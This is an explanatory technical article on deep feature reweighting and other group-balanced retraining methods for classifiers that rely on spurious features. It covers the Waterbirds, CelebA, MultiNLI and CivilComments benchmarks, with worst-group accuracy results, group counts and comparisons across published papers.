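# Group-balanced retraining with very small minority groups: worst-group accuracy, class balancing and the cost in average accuracy

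## Groups, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

Group-balanced retraining is a method for repairing a classifier that does well on most inputs but badly on some rare kind. A classifier is a model, usually a neural network in this field, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The failure on rare inputs often occurs because the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the classes mean. The method refits the network, usually only its last layer, on data in which common and rare kinds of input appear in equal numbers.

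The usual illustration is a classifier that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this task by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and the other 5% in a forest, and did the reverse with the landbirds. A network they trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. The average is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that used only the background would score 95% on data with the same mix as the training set, while getting every bird in an unusual place wrong.

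Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, confirmed that the background lowers worst-group accuracy. Their network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, and it rose to 93.7% when they tested the same network on images with plain grey backgrounds. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on metal tokens that marked the hospital where the X-ray was taken.

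The failure persists in newer work. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a Waterbirds classifier correctly labels 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. In *SpurLens* (2025), all the multimodal language models tested showed significant gaps on Waterbirds without any training on it, although such models may also make errors because the pasted pictures look artificial.

### Groups and features

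The classes in Waterbirds are landbird and waterbird. The bird itself is the *core feature*, which predicts the class on any background. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the class only among the examples that make up most of the training data. A *group* consists of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups.

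A *minority group* has far fewer training examples than the largest group, as landbirds on water and waterbirds on land do. Sometimes it is more useful to compare groups within one class. Waterbirds on water are less than a third as numerous as landbirds on land, but they are the majority among waterbirds, and waterbirds on land are the *minority group within their class*. The *group ratio* is the size of a minority group divided by the size of the majority group, so equal groups have a ratio of 1.0. Among waterbirds, the ratio is 56/1,057, or about 0.05.

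*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, chooses the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct class, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart they are. Each example has the same weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set and therefore 1.2% of the terms in the sum. In the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, standard training still eventually reached 100% training accuracy on every group. The errors appeared only on new pictures, which means that the network had memorized its few waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on others.

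### Two accuracies

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ be the fraction of test examples in group g that the classifier labels correctly, and $n_g$ the number of training examples in that group. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \, \mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g .$$

The weights $n_g/n$ in the average are the groups' shares of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues use them because the Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups. They divided each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, since otherwise it would have held too few birds in unusual places to measure accuracy on them. A classifier that was perfect on three groups and wrong on every waterbird on land would have an average accuracy of 98.8% with training weights, but 88.8% as a plain mean over the test pictures.

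Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it is measured on a single group, often a small one. CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces, has only 180 blond men in its test set, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For a standard classifier with 47.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points from sampling alone. Differences of two or three points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA are weak evidence that one method is better than another unless they hold up over repeated runs.

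The worst group is usually a minority group, but it does not have to be. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which test data differ from training data, discusses police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparity. The likely cause was noisier data for those groups. Equalizing group sizes would help little in such a case, because the worst-served groups already have plenty of examples.

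### The four benchmarks

Most research on the subject uses the same four datasets. Waterbirds is the smallest. In CelebA, the classifier must tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In CivilComments, it must label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is whether the comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, such as "no" or "never", because these words are common in contradictions.

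The training counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
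| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 94.3% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 41.7% |
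| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 58.3% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 97.8% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The Waterbirds rows may not match those in other papers, because some papers swap landbirds and waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has the same swap in its table of counts. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with LaBonte and colleagues. Landbirds are therefore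 the larger class, with 3,682 pictures against 1,113. The four group counts are the same either way, but the swap changes which class loses data when someone equalizes the classes, so it is worth checking the labels before comparing results by group.

Researchers use a validation set to choose settings such as the length of training. Sagawa and colleagues split the backgrounds evenly in the Waterbirds validation set, as in the test set, so it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the much larger training set. They warn that in a real application the validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make choosing settings harder and noisier.

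### Comparing published scores

Some of the Waterbirds labels are wrong. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbird species labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and pictures whose background already contained another bird. They corrected the labels, removed the faulty pictures, and measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for standard training, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The whole gain should not be credited to the cleaning, because others have also measured far more than 60% for standard training on the uncorrected data. Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8%, and Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%. The uncorrected version is still the usual one, and is used by LaBonte and colleagues and by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

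Much of the spread comes from how researchers run the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% by training to convergence with default settings, and 6.7% when they stopped after a single pass through the data. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues report 79.7% for standard training, compared with 41.1% from Sagawa and colleagues. An improvement over "the baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used, and comparisons are safest within a single paper.

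CivilComments exists in two versions. The table shows the one that merges all identities into a single yes-or-no feature, which gives four groups. *WILDS* keeps eight identities separate (male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion) and crosses each with the two labels, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap, since a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups. The lowest accuracy among 16 narrower groups will usually be lower than the lowest among four broad ones. Standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% in *WILDS* and 61.3% in the work of Idrissi and colleagues, who use the merged version.

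The 16-group version also reveals failures that merging can hide. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, accuracy is 60.1% on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims and 44.0% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, yet the merged version puts both in one group of 90,337 training comments. Both versions are still in use, and their scores are not comparable. Hill and colleagues merge the identities, while *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) has the 16 groups. The literature is also unreliable about which version a paper used. Hill and colleagues list Kirichenko and colleagues among those who merge, but Kirichenko and colleagues describe an evaluation on the 16 overlapping groups.

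### What "severe bias" can mean

Researchers may call a dataset severely biased because the spurious feature correlates strongly with the class, because a minority group makes up a small share of the data, or because a minority group has few examples in absolute terms.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the correlation by making versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had the usual background. Worst-group accuracy after standard training fell from 91.9% at 50% to 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%. The experiment does not isolate the effect of correlation, because at 100% the minority groups' share and count are also zero.

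A strong correlation is not necessary for failure. In CelebA 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so a rule that used gender alone could do no better than to call everybody non-blond, which is right 85.1% of the time. Standard training still left Sagawa and colleagues with 41.1% on the worst group. MultiNLI has the smallest minority share of the four benchmarks, at 0.7%, and there the spurious feature is informative only now and then: 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but just 7% of all pairs contain one. (Unequal class sizes, which MultiNLI lacks and the other three have, also affect worst-group accuracy.)

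One dataset can have smaller minority groups than another by share but larger ones by count. Consider two invented datasets of bird pictures. The first has 1,000 pictures, 500 of each class, and in each class 450 birds are on their usual background and 50 are not. The second has 200,000 pictures, 100,000 of each class, and in each class 99,000 birds are on their usual background and 1,000 are not. The second is more biased by correlation (99% against 90%) and by share (each minority group is 0.5% of the data, against 5%). But the first has fewer examples in each minority group, 50 against 1,000.

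The real benchmarks diverge in the same way. Blond men are a smaller part of CelebA than waterbirds on land are of Waterbirds, 0.9% against 1.2%, but there are 1,387 of them and only 56 of the birds. The number itself matters because a network generalizes poorly from a handful of examples, whatever fraction of the data they form. Sagawa and colleagues put this into a rule of thumb. They estimate the gap between training loss and test loss for a group as

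$$\hat\delta_g = \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where C is a constant that they tune. For the same C, the estimated gap is about five times as large for the 56 waterbirds as for the 1,387 blond men. When they added this term to the loss of each group, in a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group is fairly large, it rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

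The number of examples in the smallest group is also the most direct constraint on group-balanced retraining. Deep feature reweighting, the version that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, refits the last layer on as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains. Balancing this way would leave 200 pictures in the first invented dataset and 4,000 in the second.

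## How group-balanced retraining works, step by step

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the standard form of group-balanced retraining, treats a trained network as two parts. The *feature extractor* is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), the features. In ResNet-50, the image network that Kirichenko and colleagues used for Waterbirds and CelebA, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, known as a *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit:

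$$z(x) = W\,h(x) + b$$

DFR leaves the feature extractor alone and fits a new W and b on data with equal groups.

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend taking the retraining set from the validation data, which the network has not seen during training. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Train the whole network by standard training on the full, unbalanced training set. This step needs class labels but no group labels.
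2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Run the retraining set through the feature extractor once and save the features. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with both statistics taken from the retraining data.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which is a single linear layer, to predict the class from the features of this balanced subset.
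6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The regression in step 5 includes a penalty on large weights. It solves

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(W\tilde h(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert W\rVert_1,$$

where B is the balanced subset, $\tilde h$ stands for the rescaled features, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The term $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty (L1 regularization) sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores the corresponding features. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because the retraining set can be smaller than the number of features. On Waterbirds they had about 500 images for 2,048 features.

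Averaging the weights in step 6 gives the same logits as running all ten regressions and averaging their outputs, because each regression is linear:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(W_k \tilde h + b_k\big) = \bar W\,\tilde h + \bar b$$

The result is one ordinary last layer, so the retrained network is the same size and speed as the original. Both the penalty and the averaging improve worst-group accuracy when the retraining set is small.

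The only setting to tune is λ, the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fit the regression on one half at seven penalty strengths, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on balanced subsets of the whole validation set. This uses all the available group labels but leaves no validation data for checking the final classifier.

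The first stage needs little tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings, all without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% after standard training, and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR.

For the overlapping groups of the 16-group CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues treat each comment as a member of the smallest group that contains it.

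Kirichenko and colleagues got lower worst-group accuracy when they retrained more of the network on balanced validation data. Retraining only the last layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to fit one linear layer but far too few to train a whole image network.

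Fitting the last layer also takes little compute, because the features need to be computed only once. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on 1.2 million images in minutes, using a single GPU.

### How much data balancing keeps

If there are K groups, the smallest has $n_{\min}$ examples and the whole set has n, then a balanced subset contains

$$\frac{K\,n_{\min}}{n}$$

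of the data. The table applies this formula to the training sets of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Groups | Smallest group | Examples kept | Training set | Share kept | Share of largest group kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 56 | 224 | 4,795 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 4 | 1,387 | 5,548 | 162,770 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 1,521 | 9,126 | 206,175 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 4 | 12,731 | 50,924 | 269,038 | 18.9% | 8.6% |

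Balancing discards more than 95% of the data on three of the four benchmarks. CivilComments keeps more because its smallest group, toxic comments that mention no identity, makes up 4.7% of the training set. CelebA keeps the smallest share of its data but has about 25 times as many examples left as Waterbirds.

The ten random draws use some of the data that a single draw would discard, but only from the larger groups. On the Waterbirds training set, each draw would include 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, and the ten draws together would include about 15% of them. Every draw would include the same 56 waterbirds on land.

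Defining the groups more finely never increases the number of examples kept. Splitting every group in two by another feature doubles K, but the new smallest group has at most half as many examples as the old one. If one in ten blond men in CelebA counted as older, for example, splitting the groups by age would leave at most 138 examples in the smallest of the eight groups. Balancing would then keep at most about 1,100 pictures, down from 5,548.

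The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, which allows a balanced subset of 532 pictures, compared with 224 from the training set. On MultiNLI, the smallest validation group has 613 examples, which allows a balanced subset of 3,678, less than half of what the training set would allow.

### Why a new last layer can be enough

DFR can work only if the features already contain the information needed to classify the minority groups. The test by Kirichenko and colleagues on plain grey backgrounds indicates that they do, since worst-group accuracy rose to about 94% once the usual backgrounds were gone. It rose to the same level for a network trained with every bird on its usual background, which had seen no minority examples at all. For comparison, a network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The networks that relied on backgrounds could therefore recognize birds almost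 as well as one that had never seen a background. (With no backgrounds to distinguish, worst-group accuracy here is simply the accuracy on the harder class.)

The result also holds when the task is to classify the background and the bird is the spurious feature. In this setup, a network scored 77.4% on the worst group of ordinary pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined how the network combines the two features. They computed the logits for each full picture, for its bird alone and for its background alone, and found that

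$$z(\text{bird on background}) \approx z(\text{bird only}) + z(\text{background only}).$$

The network processes the bird and the background almost independently, and the last layer adds their contributions, a property called *logit additivity*. The evidence comes from one dataset in which the birds were pasted onto separate backgrounds, so the two parts may be harder to separate in natural photographs.

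A simplified calculation shows how the mix of groups then determines the weight of the background. Let the margin be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. Suppose that the bird always contributes α to the margin, while the background adds β if it is the usual one for that bird and subtracts β if it is not. If a share p of the birds are on their usual background, the average logistic loss is

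$$L(\beta) = p\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta)}\big) + (1-p)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)}\big).$$

With α = 1 and p = 0.95 (as in the Waterbirds training set), the loss is lowest at β ≈ 2.2. Birds on their usual background then have a margin of 3.2, and birds on the other background have a margin of −1.2, so the classifier gets all of the latter wrong even though the bird itself counts in favour of the right answer. With equal groups, p = 0.5 and the loss is lowest at β = 0, so both kinds of picture have a margin of 1 and the classifier gets both right. In a real refit α changes too, but using the background still no longer lowers the loss.

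In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested the role of the last layer more directly on CelebA. They froze several trained networks and fitted new last layers to each. Last layers fitted on group-balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of about 79% to 84%. When they fitted the last layer on the ordinary, skewed training data, worst-group accuracy was 40.0% for a network from standard training and 42.2% for the network from their DFR run. The fitting algorithm also differed, so group balance may not account for the whole gap.

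Deng and colleagues could also predict gender from the frozen features with roughly 90% to 93% accuracy. DFR leaves the spurious feature in the network, so anyone who later refits the last layer on skewed data will probably bring back the original failure.

The correction was only partial on ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a classifier with nine broad classes on objects they had placed on random backgrounds from other pictures. It predicted the class of the background in 14.8% of cases before the refit and in 11.2% after a refit on similarly mixed pictures.

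Hill and colleagues tested whether neural collapse also helps explain why retraining works. In neural collapse, the features of all examples in a class can shrink towards a single average during long training. They suspected that the majority groups dominate this average, and that fresh data, whose features have not collapsed, would lead to a better last layer. However, the features had not collapsed on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Group balance did matter, as retraining clearly improved on standard training only when the retraining set had a higher group ratio than the training set. They add that there is still no substantial theory of why networks learn core and spurious features together.

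### The original results

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with standard training and with *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), Sagawa and colleagues' method of training the whole network to minimize the worst group's loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and uses the 16-group version of CivilComments.

| Benchmark | Standard training | DFR | Gain | Group DRO |
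|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 18.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 41.4 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 8.8 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 14.5 | 69.9 |

DFR improved worst-group accuracy on every benchmark but lost some average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same as Group DRO's on CelebA and CivilComments, slightly higher on Waterbirds and three points lower on MultiNLI.

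Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. However, DFR fits the last layer on the validation data, which Group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, DFR therefore trains on 133 waterbirds on land that Group DRO never trains on, in addition to the 56 in the training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a version of DFR that draws its balanced subsets from the training set, as Group DRO does. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments, below Group DRO on all four. The network has already fitted these examples, so their features differ from those of new examples, and a last layer that suits them works less well on test data. (Leaving the minority groups out of the first stage recovered most of the loss on CelebA and CivilComments.)

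### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

DFR is still a common baseline, but many recent papers copy its scores instead of running it again. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its DFR figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from Kirichenko and colleagues. *ProME* (2026) warns that the comparisons in its table are reported rather than controlled. Such tables compare a new method with DFR results from 2022, which were obtained on other researchers' networks.

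Copying scores also introduces mistakes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) swaps Group DRO's scores for MultiNLI and CivilComments. Deng and colleagues list 92.9% as DFR's published score on CelebA, but that is its score on Waterbirds.

Some newer methods match DFR's mean worst-group accuracy over the benchmarks without any group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides each class into likely majority and minority examples by their distance from the class averages, then corrects the features and refits the classifier. Its mean over the four benchmarks is 82.0%, against 81.5% for DFR and 82.0% for Group DRO. It matches DFR only because of CivilComments, where it scores 79.5% and DFR scores 70.1%. On the other three benchmarks, DFR has the higher mean, 85.3% against 82.8%.

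Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR still performs best among last-layer retraining methods and is probably an upper limit for those that use no group labels. Li and colleagues' CivilComments score may be an exception, since their method also works on frozen features.

How well a new method compares with DFR depends on which version of DFR is used. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of minority examples in the validation set. They report 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. Their table includes only the weaker version of DFR, which refits on training data, and this makes the new method look 9.7 points better on CelebA and 13.0 points better on CivilComments. Compared with the originally reported scores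 for the version that refits on held-out data, the new method is 2.1 points better on CelebA, 0.9 points better on CivilComments and 2.0 points worse on Waterbirds.

Researchers who ran both DFR and Group DRO themselves got mixed results. Deng and colleagues measured 91.3% for DFR and 88.8% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, but 81.3% for DFR and 88.0% for Group DRO on CelebA. DFR also did better on UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two spurious features (the background and a nearby object), with 78.1% against 74.1%. However, they chose the final networks for UrbanCars by average accuracy, which may have disadvantaged either method.

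*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected models more than DFR. Both methods had the same number of minority examples, but the paper attributes the difference to Group DRO being able to change every layer and using the whole training set. DFR was much faster. It typically needed a few passes through its data, while Group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand.

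DFR failed most clearly on MultiNLI. In *UNMASK* (2026), it lowered the worst-group accuracy of the language model BERT from 62.1% to 37.9%. With RoBERTa, a related model, it made almost no difference (70.9% with DFR, 71.3% with standard training). The worst group in this test has only 87 sentence pairs, and DFR's score with BERT had a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs, but a drop of 24 points is too large to be noise alone. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a gain of 8.8 points with BERT on the same benchmark. One possible explanation is that the features in the newer experiment were worse, because DFR can only reweight what the frozen network already computes.

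## What the network learns when a group is rare or absent

DFR can only reweight existing features, so it depends on the network learning the core feature during standard training, even when that feature is barely needed to fit the data. A network can fit nearly all of its training data using the spurious feature alone when minority examples are rare, and all of it when there are none.

### Raising the correlation

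Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. They sorted the ten digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and gave each class its own colour. A fixed share of the training images had their class's colour, and the rest were randomly given one of the other four. They trained a small network from scratch, then refitted its last layer on held-out images whose colours were unrelated to the digits. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

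| Training images with their class's colour | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

For comparison, standard training on images with random colours reached 94.5%. DFR stayed within three points of that up to a correlation of 95%, then lost 11 points as the correlation rose to 99.5%. At 99.5%, each of the 20 minority groups had only about 13 training images. The retraining set was the same size in every run, with roughly 240 images per group, so the decline must come from the features.

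The classifier's initial accuracy was a poor predictor of what retraining could recover. Two networks that got every example of some group wrong had features good enough for about 80% accuracy, compared with 20% from guessing. But digits are easy to recognize, and features learned for another purpose might do almost as well.

### A spurious feature that is always right

Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with the Dominoes datasets, in which each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the class and shows a 7 or a 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). They trained networks from scratch with the halves matching in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images.

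At 95% and 99%, a new last layer fitted on balanced data almost matched networks trained without the spurious feature. At 100%, standard training gave 0% worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Retraining still gave high accuracy on the digits and the clothes, but not on the vehicles.

The check was to train a network only on the digits 0 and 1, then fit a new last layer on the balanced two-part images. This network had never seen the core feature, yet it scored 92.5% when the bottom half showed digits and 92.1% when it showed clothes, but only 61.4% when it showed vehicles. The networks trained on two-part images at 95% and 99% correlation beat it on every dataset. Those trained at 100% clearly beat it only on MNIST-MNIST, where they scored about 99%. The good result on clothes at 100% is therefore no evidence that the network learned about clothes from its training labels. On vehicles,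 retraining did little better than guessing, which would give 50%.

The earlier margin calculation, with α for the core feature, β for the spurious feature and p for the share of examples that follow the correlation, also shows why the last few conflicting examples matter so much. If the network has so far learned only the spurious feature (α = 0), the logistic loss is lowest at β = log(p/(1−p)). The rate at which the loss would then fall as α grows is

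$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=0} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Before the network has learned either feature, this rate is 0.5 whatever the correlation. Once the network has fitted the spurious feature, the rate is 0.32 at a correlation of 80%, 0.095 at 95%, 0.01 at 99.5% and zero at 100%. At 100% there are no conflicting examples, so the network can learn the core feature only early in training, before it has fitted the data using the spurious feature.

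The spurious feature often comes first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the network initially learns the spurious feature faster if

$$s_{\text{spurious}}\,(2p-1) > s_{\text{core}},$$

where the two s terms are the strengths of the features. A digit is a much simpler signal than the difference between a car and a truck, so MNIST-CIFAR is a case where the core feature is likely to come too late.

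Even a few conflicting examples can keep a network from relying entirely on the spurious feature. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) tried to force this reliance with a loss that favours easy examples. When 1% of the training examples were conflicting, the networks still did better on unbiased test data than networks trained directly on labels for the spurious feature, both on coloured digits and on photographs of faces.

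### Leaving the minority groups out of the first stage

Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the minority groups from the first stage on the standard benchmarks and used them only for retraining. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, with that of DFR on minority examples the network had already seen in the first stage. Both versions take their balanced subsets from the training set.

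| Benchmark | Standard training, no minority groups | DFR, minority examples new | DFR, minority examples reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 | 58.0 |

The removal was more severe on some benchmarks than on others. In CelebA it excluded only the blond men. About a quarter of the women are blond, so the network still had to learn hair colour to distinguish them from the other women. In CivilComments it left only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that mention none, so the spurious feature, mention of an identity, predicted toxicity perfectly. Retraining still raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 58 points, but it stayed below the 70.1% that DFR reached with all groups in the first stage and held-out data for retraining.

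A network can do better after training on less data. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch, described earlier, between the features of examples the network has already fitted and those of new ones. If the network has memorized a particular blond man, for instance, his features may indicate "blond" so strongly that the regression can classify him correctly without giving less weight to gender.

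They checked this by plotting the features of Waterbirds pictures along the two main directions of variation. The features of reused minority examples differed visibly from those of test examples, while the features of new ones did not. Yet Waterbirds is the one benchmark where new examples did not help, since the difference between 89.9% and 90.2% is within the noise. The explanation is plausible, but the plot does not show how much the difference in features lowers accuracy.

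When minority examples are few and there is no separate validation data, these results suggest saving the minority examples for the second stage. On CelebA this gave 89.0%, about the same as the 88.3% from retraining on the validation set.

### How much comes from pretraining

Before training on these benchmarks, the networks for Waterbirds and CelebA had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and those for text had trained on books and Wikipedia. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how this pretraining affected results on the image benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR on validation data, in percent.

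| First stage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Benchmark only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |

Waterbirds has fewer than 4,800 training pictures, too few to learn to recognize birds from scratch. Without pretraining, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and retraining raised it only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 pictures, pretraining added only about three points.

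An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% after retraining, so the 89.9% on Waterbirds without minority groups shows little about what a network learns from skewed data. ColorMNIST and Dominoes give better evidence because their networks started from random weights.

The skewed training data were still useful. When Kirichenko and colleagues left them out and fine-tuned all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation set, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR, which does use the skewed data, scored almost four points higher on both.

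Newer pretrained networks can make the first stage of training on the benchmark unnecessary. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) applied DFR to frozen features from DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4% with the smallest network (21 million parameters), 94.0% with a medium one and 96.4% with the largest (1.1 billion). DFR added 17.7 points with the smallest network but only 3.6 with the largest, where an ordinary last layer fitted without balancing already reached 92.8%.

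Larger networks did not solve harder problems. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated photographs, DFR reached 49.9%, 69.7% and 73.9% with the same three networks. When Rammohan and colleagues cropped the pictures around the main object before computing the features, DFR with the smallest network rose from 49.9% to 64.6%. Evidently, the network's features for the whole picture left out some of what it could recognize. On a set of cat and dog photographs, DFR with the largest network reached 74.2%, slightly below the 76.8% of the unbalanced last layer.

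### Features that mix the two signals

A network may also detect the core feature but combine it with the spurious one before the last layer. Many image networks compute each feature at every position in a grid over the picture, then average over the grid. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that this averaging limits DFR. If the same feature responds to a truck in one place and a digit in another, the last layer receives only the average, so it cannot drop the spurious part without losing some of the core information.

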